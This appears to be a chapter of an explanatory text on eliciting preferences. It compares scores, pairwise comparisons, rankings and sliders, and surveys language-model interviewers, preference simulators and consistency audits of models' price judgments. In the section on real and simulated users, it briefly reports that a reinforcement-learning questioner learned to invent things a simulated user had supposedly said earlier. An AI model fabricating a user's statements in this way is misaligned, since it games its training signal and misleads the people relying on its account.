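Anyone can sort scores into an order, so scores seem to contain everything that comparisons would. Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups.

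| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
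| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

People made fewer errors when they compared two things directly, so they evidently don't compare them by scoring each one in their heads. The largest gains came in tasks with a right answer, though. The two tasks closest to asking for preferences, which used taglines and search results, had no right answer, so Shah and colleagues counted disagreements between people as errors. The gains there were only two and five percentage points. The times are also less impressive than they look, because they cover a whole task and people probably gave fewer answers when the items were grouped into pairs.

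Fewer errors per answer don't guarantee a better final estimate, because each comparison also carries less information. Shah and colleagues worked out the trade-off for d items and n answers. If the random error in a score has variance σ_c², the best method that uses scores has an average squared error per item of

d σ_c² / n

For comparisons with noise variance σ_o², they proved that the error is at most

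(5/κ²) · d σ_o² / n, where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) · [1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)]

B is the furthest any item's quality can be from the average, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Both errors contain the factor d/n, so which format is better doesn't depend on the number of items or answers. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) confirms this with a later version of the bounds.

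The formula is little help in choosing a format for a particular survey. Since κ can't exceed 1/4, the factor 5/κ² is at least 80, so comparisons are guaranteed to do better only if the noise variance of scores is at least 80 times that of comparisons. For smaller differences, the bounds usually don't show which format is better. The factor also grows without limit as comparisons become more reliable, because people who never make mistakes reveal only the order of the items, not the distances between them.

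Shah and colleagues compared the final estimates directly. They repeatedly drew five people from each group and fitted the two models to their answers. For distances between cities, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, it was 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores, a difference far smaller than the variation from one draw to the next. They recommend a small trial with questions whose answers are known. Such a trial is possible for counting spelling mistakes but not for a traveller's preferences, because nobody has the correct answers to check against.

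### What badly calibrated ratings still contain

If every rater uses the scale differently, only the order of each person's ratings may be worth keeping. Correcting for the differences is hard. John Langford, programme chair of a 2012 machine-learning conference, reported that adjusting for lenient and strict reviewers generally made matters worse.

Wang and Shah (2018) proved in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that ratings contain more information than rankings, even if nobody knows how the reviewers use the scale. Suppose a strict reviewer would give the better of two papers a 4 and the worse a 2, while a lenient reviewer would give them a 9 and a 7. The papers are assigned at random, one to each reviewer. One rating per reviewer produces no rankings, so someone who ignores the numbers can only guess. Always choosing the paper with the higher mark is no better, because that is always the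 lenient reviewer's paper, which is the better one only half the time.

The size of the gap contains the missing information. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, the marks are 9 and 2, a gap of 7. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse paper, they are 7 and 4, a gap of 3. Wang and Shah choose the higher-marked paper with probability

[1 + w(gap)] / 2, where for example w(gap) = gap / (1 + gap)

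When the gap is 7, the higher mark belongs to the better paper, and the method picks that paper 93.75 percent of the time. When the gap is 3, the higher mark belongs to the worse paper, which the method picks 87.5 percent of the time, so it is right only 12.5 percent of the time. Averaged over the two possible assignments, it is right 53 percent of the time. The method provably beats a coin flip for any two reviewers, provided each would give the better paper a higher mark. No method without a random element can guarantee this. An extension to longer lists, where each reviewer scores two papers, recovers the full order more often than any method based on rankings alone, averaged over all possible orders.

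The advantage is small, and the method loses accuracy when the scores are reliable. In one simulation, a reviewer added a full point to papers whose true values lay between 0 and 1. At its best setting, the method chose correctly about 54.5 percent of the time. When both reviewers reported the true values, it chose correctly about 62.5 percent of the time, while trusting those scores would have been right every time. A company would probably do better to have each reviewer rate several papers, so it can learn how that reviewer uses the scale. Wang and Shah also limit their claim to careful work such as peer review. In quick online tasks, a person's scores may not match their own rankings.

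### Options side by side and alone

A comparison also shows people two options together, while people often rate or price one option at a time. In *The evaluability hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 for the smaller one and $20 for the larger one. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller one and $27 for the larger one.

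According to Hsee's evaluability hypothesis, people judging an option alone give more weight to attributes that are easy to evaluate, even if other attributes are more important. For example, few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. When people see two dictionaries together, they can easily judge the number of entries, and the cover matters less.

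The effect can lead people to prefer an option that is plainly worse. In Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets had the opposite preference. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) describe their replication, *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, as mostly successful. According to a conference abstract, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), the replication had 403 participants. The effect appeared in all three studies for which the abstract gives figures, with sizes of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 originally. There was weaker support for the more obvious result, that people prefer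 more when they see both options.

In the preference reversal experiments described earlier, people usually saw two bets together when choosing but one at a time when pricing. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* (2004), people preferred the riskier bets when they saw them separately and the safer ones when they saw them together, whether they chose or named a price. Slovic and colleagues found no such shift when people rated delayed payments one at a time, so the way options are shown may explain some reversals but not all.

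Showing people the options together is clearly right for the dinnerware, because extra intact plates can't make a set worse. It is less clearly right in other cases. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) repeats an example collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and has no convictions. People tend to rate the second candidate higher when they see each alone, and the first higher when they see both. Seeing both makes the job numbers easier to judge, but it doesn't make the conviction less important.

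People also tend to experience options one at a time. A traveller comparing two flights may pay $40 extra to arrive 15 minutes earlier because the times are next to each other on the screen. If they had taken the later flight, they might never have noticed the difference. An assistant could instead show each duration with the usual range for the route, which helps the traveller interpret the number without drawing attention to a small difference.

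### Ranking, grouping and picking favourites

A comparison can involve more than two options. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) tested three formats on 50 people recruited online. In the pairwise format, people compared their current favourite with a new option. In the ranking format, they placed each new option in a growing ranked list, and in the clustering format they picked a favourite and sorted the rest into two groups. The options were job offers that differed in salary, days of work from home and length of probation. Participants answered according to a description of someone else's preferences, so the experimenters could tell how good each chosen job was.

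Simulated users found better options by ranking than by pairwise comparison. Real users had one minute each for ranking, clustering and pairwise comparison, and all three formats led to jobs of similar quality. They answered about 15 pairwise questions in that minute, compared with 8 to 10 questions in the other formats, which may have cancelled out the advantage of ranking. People most often named ranking as the format they would want in a real tool, although slightly more of them found it too much effort. They liked clustering least, which surprised the researchers, who had expected it to be the easiest.

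Zintgraf and colleagues then asked two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam to choose among 75 traffic-signal settings that differed on 11 measures of delays and queues. The experts stopped when they were satisfied, which took 20 and 22 questions when they compared pairs and 8 and 12 when they ranked. Both preferred ranking. They chose the same setting when they ranked and different ones when they compared pairs, but with only two experts, that difference could easily be chance.

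In *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) timed 408 online workers as they dragged New York hotels into order. Each hotel had a guest rating, a price and travel times to Times Square and the nearest airport. Ranking a full list took an average of 5.33 seconds per hotel. Ranking only the best k of ten hotels took 32.25 seconds plus 1.38 seconds for each hotel ranked.

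Comparing a pair therefore takes about 11 seconds, and ranking all ten hotels takes about 53, roughly as long as five comparisons. Five comparisons have at most 32 possible sets of answers, while ten hotels have about 3.6 million possible orders, which would take about 22 yes-or-no answers to distinguish. Naming only the favourite of ten takes about 34 seconds and gives little more information than three yes-or-no answers, so it is no more efficient than comparing pairs. People apparently spend most of the time reading about the hotels, and ordering them afterwards adds little.

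In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, a system that weighed information against these times often asked for full rankings, and with one of its selection rules it almost always did. But the experiment measured how long people took, not how carefully they ordered the hotels near the bottom. The simulated users followed the assumed model through the whole list, while real people may place the last few hotels arbitrarily.

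When many people answer, each may not need to give a full ranking. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, asked 432 people about the populations of countries, the earnings of films and the auction prices of paintings. Each question showed five of 36 items. Participants gave their own answer and predicted how others would answer, and SP voting favoured answers that were more popular than predicted. When participants only ticked two items, unranked, for both their answer and their prediction, the method recovered the true ranking of all 36 about as well as when they ranked all five. Participants also found ticking easier. But these were factual questions, and errors could cancel out across people, whereas an assistant learning one traveller's taste has only that person's answers.

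### Sliders and degrees of preference

A slider keeps the two options side by side and also records how much better one is. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), Nils Wilde and colleagues showed people two movements by a robot and let them place a slider anywhere between them. A slider near the middle means the movements are almost equally good, which an ordinary choice can't express. In simulations, the robot learned more efficiently from slider answers than from choices, and the slider also did better in two user studies.

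People also use sliders differently, which is a milder form of the problem with ratings. One person may push the slider to the end for any clear preference, while another does so only when one option is disastrous. Wilde and colleagues accounted for this with a probabilistic model of how people use the slider, so the benefit depends partly on that model being right. How far someone pushes the slider still can't reverse which movement they are recorded as preferring, whereas two separate ratings by a distracted person might.

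### Ratings and rankings of chatbot responses

Developers who train language models have mostly relied on comparisons, but some ask for a degree of preference. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta had people choose the better of two responses and say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or only negligibly better. It then trained the reward model with the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

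where r is a response's score, σ is the logistic function and m is a margin that increases with the stated preference. A pair marked "significantly better" therefore pushes the two scores further apart. The size of m for each label was Meta's decision, so the labels supplied an order of strengths and the developers turned it into numbers.

In an early study, *Peering Through Preferences*, Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover (2023) collected ratings and rankings of the same responses from people and from a language model. The ratings and rankings implied conflicting preferences about 60 percent of the time, both for people and for the model. Some of these conflicts probably come from ties, for example when someone gives two responses a 5 but picks one in a direct comparison. But people also seemed to judge different things when rating than when comparing. They gave higher ratings to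 denser responses and paid more attention to accuracy when comparing.

The format also affected which model seemed better. Models trained on rankings beat models trained on ratings when evaluators compared responses, but not when evaluators rated them. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons may therefore see an improvement that would not appear if evaluators rated the responses instead.

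Researchers at Nvidia later added comparisons to an existing set of rated responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). This let them train some reward models on ratings and others on comparisons of the same responses, which earlier datasets had not allowed. They also proposed a method that uses both.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum (2025) make a stronger case for numbers by proving that no method based only on comparisons can reliably find the model people would like best. Suppose that on six questions out of ten, model A writes a slightly nicer response, which is worth 10 cents to the user each time. On the other four, model B avoids a serious error, which is worth $1 each time. Comparisons favour A by six to four, but B is worth $3.40 more in total. This is the same problem as in the example of Ruth and Omar, but with questions in place of people.

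Whitfill and Slocum collected 25,000 judgements of response quality by asking people what they would be willing to pay. Models that also learned from these judgements did better on standard tests than models that learned from comparisons alone. The proof shows that information about the size of each improvement must come from somewhere, but not that willingness to pay measures it accurately. Anchors and response mode can shift these prices like any others. The better test results suggest that the prices contained useful information about the size of improvements, even if the dollar amounts were unreliable.

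### Do people repeat their comparisons?

Comparisons avoid the problems of a numeric scale, but people don't always give the same answer twice. The kidney-allocation research by Boerstler and colleagues (2024), described earlier, consisted of two studies, one with simple descriptions of the patients and one with more complicated ones. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order of presentation changing. On the controversial questions, they departed from their own majority answer an average of 10 to 18 percent of the time.

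These rates are higher than they may seem, because someone who flipped a coin every time would depart from their own majority answer only about 38 percent of the time over ten sessions. That figure is below 50 percent because whichever answer came up more often counts as the majority. The rates varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of about 14 or 15 percentage points, so some participants hardly ever switched and others switched almost as often as someone flipping a coin.

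People also switched more often on questions that took them longer to answer. That fits the response model, but the order of the patients changed between sessions. Someone who leans towards the first patient listed could have switched for that reason alone. The model also doesn't account for the day-to-day changes in people's weights.

Asking again on another day helps if the errors are independent. If someone chooses one patient over another 82 percent of the time, a single session will give the opposite answer 18 percent of the time, and the majority answer from three sessions will be the opposite about 9 percent of the time. Asking the same question three times in one sitting may help much less, because the person may remember their first answer or be in the same mood throughout.

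## Language models as interviewers and as stand-ins for people

In most of the systems described so far, a designer fixed the form of every question in advance. A language model can instead act as an interviewer, writing a new question after each reply and reading answers in the traveller's own words. The information still comes from the traveller. The model can also act as a stand-in, reading a short description of what the traveller wants and supplying the prices or ratings itself. Any number the description leaves open then comes from the model.

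### Interviews in free text

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call their interviewing method generative active task elicitation, or GATE. It requires no training, only two prompts to a language model, which in their main experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4. An interview has three steps:

1. The first prompt describes the task, such as learning what someone likes to read, and includes the conversation so far. It tells the model to write the question whose answer would reveal the most, and to keep it short and free of jargon.
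2. The person replies in as much detail as they like, and the model writes another question. This continues for five minutes.
3. The second prompt contains the whole conversation and a new case, such as an article's title and summary. The model replies with the probability that this person would want to read the article.

The researchers tried three kinds of question. Some interviews used invented examples ("Are you interested in the following article?"), some used yes-or-no questions about general tastes, and some used open-ended questions, such as what the person does in their free time and why.

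Their example shows why an interview might help. A reader describing their tastes unaided mentions science, artificial intelligence and space, and says they dislike finance. When an interviewer asks about hobbies, the same reader says they play tennis and read a lot about it. A recommender that relied only on the first description would have no reason to suggest an article about a tennis match.

### What 388 people did

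Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested GATE on three tasks. The first two were to predict which of 16 articles a person would want to read and in which of 28 situations they would think it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. In the third, people judged whether 54 strings of text looked like valid email addresses, which tests their beliefs about a rule more than their preferences.

Each of the 388 participants used one method for one task, then judged all the test cases. In every task, one group spent up to five minutes writing a description of their views instead of being interviewed. The article task had two more comparison groups, who said whether they liked real articles from a large collection. One group saw articles picked at random, and the other saw articles drawn in turn from 15 clusters for variety.

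The researchers scored each method by the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If the model gave a 0.8 probability that the person wanted to read an article, it scored 0.8 when they did and 0.2 when they didn't. After each minute, the researchers measured the improvement over a model with no information about the person. They then took the area under the curve of improvement over time, so a method whose predictions improved a lot in the first minute scored higher than one that took all five minutes to improve as much.

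By this measure, open-ended questions did better than every comparison method for articles and emails, and about as well as people's own descriptions for the stolen bread. The email result is less impressive than it sounds, because the descriptions people wrote there made predictions slightly worse than having no information, and only the invented examples were significantly better. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu".

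After the full five minutes, GATE's final predictions were still generally better than those of the other methods, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The researchers conclude that GATE learns faster and then levels off. Faster learning would still be valuable, since few travellers will talk to a booking assistant for five minutes. But groups of 19 to 31 people are too small to show precisely how much of the advantage remains at the end.

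Participants rated how mentally demanding their task was from 1 to 7. They generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no. But one group rated "writing your answer" and the other "interacting with the chatbot", so part of the difference may come from the wording.

People evidently don't notice what they have left out of a description of their preferences until they see a concrete case. Those who described their reading tastes rated their descriptions 5.3 out of 7 on average for covering what mattered, but only 3.9 after seeing the test articles. On the stolen-bread question, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

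An interviewer could also change the preferences it is trying to learn. To check this, the researchers compared how often people in the interview and description groups said yes to each test case, and found no shift. That rules out a large push in one direction, but an interview that made some people stricter and others more lenient could leave the averages unchanged.

### Misread answers and unnecessary questions

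Free text moves some of the difficulty from the person to the model that interprets the reply. One participant answered "no" when the interviewer asked whether an email address should contain at least one period after the @ symbol, then accepted "user@domain.edu". When the researchers used the newer GPT-4o to make predictions, it took the "no" to mean the person would reject this address. The researchers describe the answer as noise, but the person may have meant only that a period isn't compulsory. In that case, the two answers were consistent and the question was ambiguous.

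Language models can also stay on one topic too long when interviewing people. One person interviewed by Mixtral, an open model that performed about as well as GPT-4 overall, mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction and then got question after question about it. When they asked to talk about running instead, the model asked whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies.

GATE also has no explicit measure of its remaining uncertainty. It prompts the model to ask an informative question, but doesn't calculate the expected value of information or check whether any answer would change the decision. This can lead to needless questions, as Li, Lin and colleagues found with more recent models in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026). They built 4,320 small problems about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. In half of them, the model already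 had enough information to act. For example, a group might not have said which of two apartments it prefers, but a third is the best choice either way. In the other half, the model had to ask a question or propose relaxing a constraint.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right kind of decision in 93 percent of the problems. It erred in 14 percent of the cases where it should have acted, which accounted for 303 of its 321 errors. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet erred in 22 percent of those cases, which accounted for 468 of its 551 errors. The prompt also mattered a great deal. In a separate set of paired problems, Astra got both problems in a pair right 77 percent of the time with the original instructions and 98 percent of the time when the instructions specified what each reply had to contain. These problems were artificial and involved no human participants, so we can't infer from them how often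 an assistant would bother a real traveller.

### Letting a Bayesian model choose the question

A hybrid system uses a probability model to choose the questions and a language model to handle words, which it does well. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the first half of this idea to an assistant that knows nothing about a new user. Its system, CAPE, learns how a user wants a question answered, such as whether they like humour, formal definitions or worked examples.

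CAPE uses complete profiles of earlier users to fit a regression for each criterion, which predicts a user's preference on that criterion from their preferences on the others. It asks a new user about the criterion it is least certain of, or the one whose answer would reveal most about the rest, and uses the reply to update all its predictions. After five questions, it passes the predicted profile to a language model, which writes the response. In one example, CAPE first asks about conversational tone. It then asks users who strongly want it about humour, and users who strongly dislike it about formal definitions.

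Bose and colleagues scored the responses on a scale where 0 is a response that ignores the user's preferences and 100 is one written using the user's true profile. The table shows results on four sets of problems. The reinforcement-learning system is a language model that learned to ask questions by trial and error, receiving a score only at the end of each conversation.

| Problems | Average user's profile, no questions | Reinforcement learning | CAPE |
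|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social reasoning | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |

CAPE did best throughout, though it has about 12,000 parameters and the language model has eight billion. Most of its success comes from information about what people in general want, since a response written for the average user already scored between 72 and 82 and the five questions added only four to six points. Choosing the questions adaptively rather than at random saved about one question.

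CAPE also uses numeric answers. People reply on a scale from 1 ("strongly avoid") to 5 ("strongly prefer") or state no preference, and the regression treats the ratings as measured quantities. One of the comparison systems, a language model that wrote its own questions, received a similar template as an example, "On a scale of 1-5, how much detail would you like?" A conversational interface can therefore have all the problems of a rating scale. Bose and colleagues leave free-form questions and answers to future work.

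The users in their tests were simulated. A language model played each user from a hidden profile that already contained a number from 1 to 5 for each preference. The tests therefore avoided two problems with rating scales that arise with real people, who have to turn vague feelings into numbers and may use the same scale differently.

### Turning sentences into evidence

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete hybrid, tested on investment advice. The system represents an investor by weights on dimensions such as risk and income, and keeps 200 weighted guesses about those weights. For each possible question, it calculates how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the ranking of the available portfolios, with some adjustments to stop one kind of question from dominating. The possible questions include ones that compare portfolios, compare dimensions,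 or ask about strict rules, such as a limit on risk. The system sends only the selected question to a language model, which puts it into words.

The investor can also write a statement in their own words. In a single call, the language model then gives each dimension a signed score for how strongly the statement bears on it and in which direction. GUIDE uses these scores to adjust the probabilities of its 200 guesses by a limited amount, so written statements and choices between two portfolios update the same model.

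The language model must get the sign of each score right. In one of GUIDE's examples, a higher weight on "risk tolerance" favours portfolios with less risk. If the model scored "I love volatility" by the dimension's name instead of its definition, the system would move towards lower-risk portfolios, which the investor doesn't want. Someone reading the conversation wouldn't see the mistake, because it would be in the conversion of the statement into a score.

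Tiwari and colleagues simulated five investors, from an aggressive young one to a cautious retiree, 50 times each. After every question, the system recommended one of 75 portfolios. The table shows the average regret of these recommendations. OPEN and PEBOL are earlier systems that also combine Bayesian methods with language models.

| Questions asked | GUIDE | GUIDE, comparisons only | OPEN | PEBOL |
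|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.279 | 0.678 | 0.651 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.560 | 0.461 |
| 10 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.457 | 0.392 |
| 15 | 0.081 | 0.027 | 0.455 | 0.348 |

GUIDE starts well ahead, partly because it takes its initial estimates from a national survey of American investors. Its regret then doubles between the fifth question and the fifteenth, while the version limited to comparisons keeps improving. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that late questions of less-used types worsen estimates that were already good. That points to a faulty model of how people answer some of those questions, because more answers shouldn't make recommendations worse on average if the system interprets them correctly. They note that GUIDE would normally stop before this happened, but a system can rely on stopping early only if it can detect when its estimates are good.

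### Real and simulated users

Only one of these three systems has faced live human answers.

| System | Who answered | Form of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | 388 people | Free text |
| CAPE | Language models with hidden profiles | 1 to 5, or no preference |
| GUIDE | A language model playing five investors | Choices, rules and free text |

With simulated users, researchers can run thousands of interviews and know the right answers, but simulated users can also be too agreeable. When Bose and colleagues tried simulated users that elaborated on their answers, the reinforcement-learning system learned to invent things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user accepted them. The researchers switched to simulated users that answered briefly and volunteered nothing. GUIDE's simulated investors give it a different advantage, because their hidden preferences are a weighted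 sum of portfolio features, which closely matches the kind of formula GUIDE fits.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested how far such simulations can be trusted by repeating their experiment with GPT-4 in place of the participants. For articles and emails, the methods that worked best with simulated users generally also worked best with people, but for the question about stealing bread they didn't. The simulated users there were told, for example, to follow a Kantian code of ethics, but few people's views on stealing bread fit into one sentence. A simulation may therefore be a reasonable first test for an assistant that learns reading tastes, but a poor one where people's reasons are complicated or conflict.

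### When the model supplies the numbers

Using a language model as a stand-in saves the person even more effort. The traveller writes a sentence or two, and the system asks the model its numeric questions. It then fits a utility function to the answers and chooses on the traveller's behalf. The first section described one such system, in which a model estimated how many Swiss francs a certain kind of traveller would pay to save an hour.

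This makes sense only if the answers could all come from one utility function. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, using two kinds of query. An item query describes a flight, apartment or hotel room without its listed price and asks for the most the person would pay. An offer-pair query describes two items with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the two offers equally good. A positive answer means the second offer is better.

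Ford and colleagues assume that the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price. They assume nothing about how the item's value depends on duration, floor area or anything else, so a badly fitting additive model can't explain a failure.

Suppose a model's item queries value one hotel room at $400 and another at $520, and the rooms cost $300 and $380. The first offer is then worth $100 more than its price and the second $140 more, so the second is better by

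(520 − 380) − (400 − 300) = $40

If the model answers $10 when asked about the pair directly, its answer is off by $30, or 9 percent of the average price. At these prices, the second room is still the better choice by either method. If the second room's price rises by $20, it is still better by $20 according to the item values, but the first room is better by $10 according to the direct answer.

This cross-check between the two kinds of query was one of two consistency tests. The other, a path test, used only offer-pair queries. If a model rates the second offer $25 above the first, and a third offer $15 above the second, it should rate the third $40 above the first. All three questions have the same wording, so a change of template can't explain any difference from $40.

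### The audit of six models

Ford and colleagues wrote three short descriptions of a person for each of the three domains. One traveller, for example, mainly wants a short trip and would pay "somewhat more" for it. For each description, they asked about single items and about pairs of offers, for a total of 300 queries. They put each query to each model 15 times, each time in a new conversation, which gave 4,500 answers per model. They then averaged each query's 15 answers to reduce random variation.

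A test failed if the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss excluded zero. A consistent model should fail about 5 percent of the time. A reversal means the two methods reliably favoured different offers.

| Model | Path test failed (of 96) | Path test reversed | Cross-check failed (of 48) | Cross-check reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 4.2% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 1.0% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
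| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 0% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 0% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 2.1% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 0% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The cross-check failed more often than the path test in every model, and its misses were generally larger. Changing the kind of question therefore caused more disagreement than taking a different route through questions of the same kind.

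Qwen failed the fewest tests, but it wasn't the most consistent model. Ford and colleagues also found the item values that best fit all the answers for each description, and measured the typical error that remained. In the example above, the best-fitting room values are $410 and $510, which leave an error of $10 in each of the three answers. On hotels, Qwen's remaining error averaged 45 percent of the price, the largest of any model. Its answers evidently varied so much from one call to the next that the tests often couldn't tell a real disagreement from chance. A designer who picked the model with the fewest failed tests would therefore be picking an erratic one.

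Five of the six models failed an overall consistency test for all nine descriptions, and Qwen failed it for four. The next table shows the results by domain. The first column gives the lowest and highest remaining error among the six models, as a share of the price, and the other columns total the cross-checks from all six.

| Domain | Remaining error | Cross-check failed | Missed by at least 25% of the price | Reversed |
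|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 2.1–5.0% | 76% | 6% | 11% |
| Apartments | 1.6–6.1% | 63% | 3% | 6% |
| Hotels | 18.9–44.9% | 85% | 51% | 1% |

Hotels had by far the largest errors and the fewest reversals. The hotel offers combined three ratings, from half a star to five stars, with prices of $100, $550 and $1,000, so one offer in a pair was probably often much better than the other and stayed ahead despite a large error. For flights, smaller errors were enough to change which offer ranked higher. The size of an error in dollars therefore doesn't reliably show how often it would lead to the wrong booking.

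The hotel figures also aren't strictly comparable with the others. The hotel fit used three room values to explain 23 answers for each hotel description, while the flight fit used 19 values to explain 38. With more values to adjust, the flight fit can match inconsistent answers more closely. Some hotel offers were bizarre, such as a half-star room for $1,000, and a language model might infer from the price that the room was better than its rating.

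A smaller experiment divided a single change, such as a longer flight, into more and more steps. The sum of the answers differed from the direct answer by an average of 0.5 to 8.3 percent of the price with two steps and 10.5 to 36.2 percent with 16 steps, depending on the model. An error of $2 per step in the same direction would add up to $32 after 16 steps, so a system shouldn't price a four-hour delay by adding up answers about 15-minute delays. The experiment used only four such sequences, too few to show how the error grows in general.

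### Coherence and fidelity

Ford and colleagues used no human data. Their audit measures coherence (whether a model's answers fit together), not fidelity (whether the answers match what the person wants). A model that valued every flight at $300 for every traveller could pass both tests perfectly, even though its answers would not depend on the traveller's preferences. For two flights costing $250 and $280, its answer would be that the second must become $30 cheaper, exactly as its item values imply.

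Some inconsistency may come from the descriptions. "Somewhat more" doesn't say how much an hour is worth, so the model has to supply a figure, which may differ between kinds of question. A real traveller on a tight budget might also violate the assumption that price simply subtracts from value, since an extra $100 matters more when it uses up the last of the money. The audit used one wording for each kind of query and didn't let the models see their earlier answers, though seeing them might have helped the models stay consistent.

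Testing how faithfully a model stands in for people requires answers from those people. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded answers to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects like religion, politics and trust. The system estimates a person's values from some of their answers, adjusts a language model accordingly, and predicts which statements the same person chose on unseen questions. It can also choose which questions to use and when to stop. It stopped after 6 percent of the questionnaire and kept 94 percent of the improvement it got from the full set of answers.

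As a control, Xu and colleagues gave the system a different person's profile. If the predictions had been just as good, the system would only have learned what people in general think. On the World Values Survey, the part of the system that infers values was 8.7 percentage points more accurate with the right person's profile. But the answers came from people who had already completed the survey, so the test doesn't show how they would have responded to a short interview with the questions in a different order. It also covered only which statement people agreed with, and a model could predict agreement accurately but still be far off on what an hour is worth to someone in dollars.

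Ford and colleagues suggest putting both kinds of query to the people who write the descriptions. This would show which kind of model answer is closer to what those people say, and whether the models' answers contradict each other more than people's do. It might also show that imitating people conflicts with giving consistent answers. People often state different preferences when they price options than when they compare them, so a model that imitated a traveller perfectly could fail the cross-check because the traveller would too.

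## Reaching good decisions from imprecise answers

When a traveller's stated price and choices conflict, the assistant needs to resolve the conflict only if it affects the booking. Likewise, a single answer needs to be only accurate enough to determine which booking to make.

### How accurate the number must be

Suppose a traveller is choosing between two flights, A and B, and their answers so far imply that A is worth between $800 and $1,000 to them and B between $980 and $1,200. The ranges overlap, so A could still be the better flight. But if the system books B, the traveller loses at most $20, which happens if A is worth $1,000 and B only $980. Further questions can't improve the choice by more than that, even though each range is at least $200 wide.

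The average gain is much smaller. If the two values are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, A is better less than half a percent of the time, and perfect information would be worth about three cents.

The same reasoning works for a single unknown number. Suppose one travel plan costs $300 more than another and saves 1.2 hours. The faster plan is better only if an hour is worth more than 300/1.2, or $250. If an hour is really worth v dollars, picking the wrong plan loses 1.2 × |v − 250| dollars.

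| True value of an hour | Better plan | Loss from picking the other |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | Slower | $180 |
| $240 | Slower | $12 |
| $260 | Faster | $12 |
| $400 | Faster | $180 |

A traveller who can't decide whether an hour of their time is worth $80 or $160 has still given enough information to identify their better option. One who hesitates between $240 and $260 hasn't, but the wrong choice would cost them only $12.

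### Asking at the break-even point

The assistant doesn't need to know exactly how much the traveller values an hour to make this decision. Instead of asking, "What is an hour of your time worth?", it could ask, "Would you pay $300 to arrive 1 hour 12 minutes earlier?" The traveller answers yes or no about this trip, and the assistant doesn't have to work out whether a stated price was per hour or per trip. But the answer only shows whether the traveller values an hour at more or less than $250, so a later trip with a different break-even point may need another question.

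The $250 may act as an anchor, even if the assistant mentions only the total price and the time. Under the earlier formula, which averages the person's own impression with the anchor, this doesn't change the correct answer to the break-even question, because an average of the two can't fall on the other side of the anchor. For example, if someone's impression is $200 and the anchor has a weight of 0.23, their price rises to $211.50, which is still below $250.

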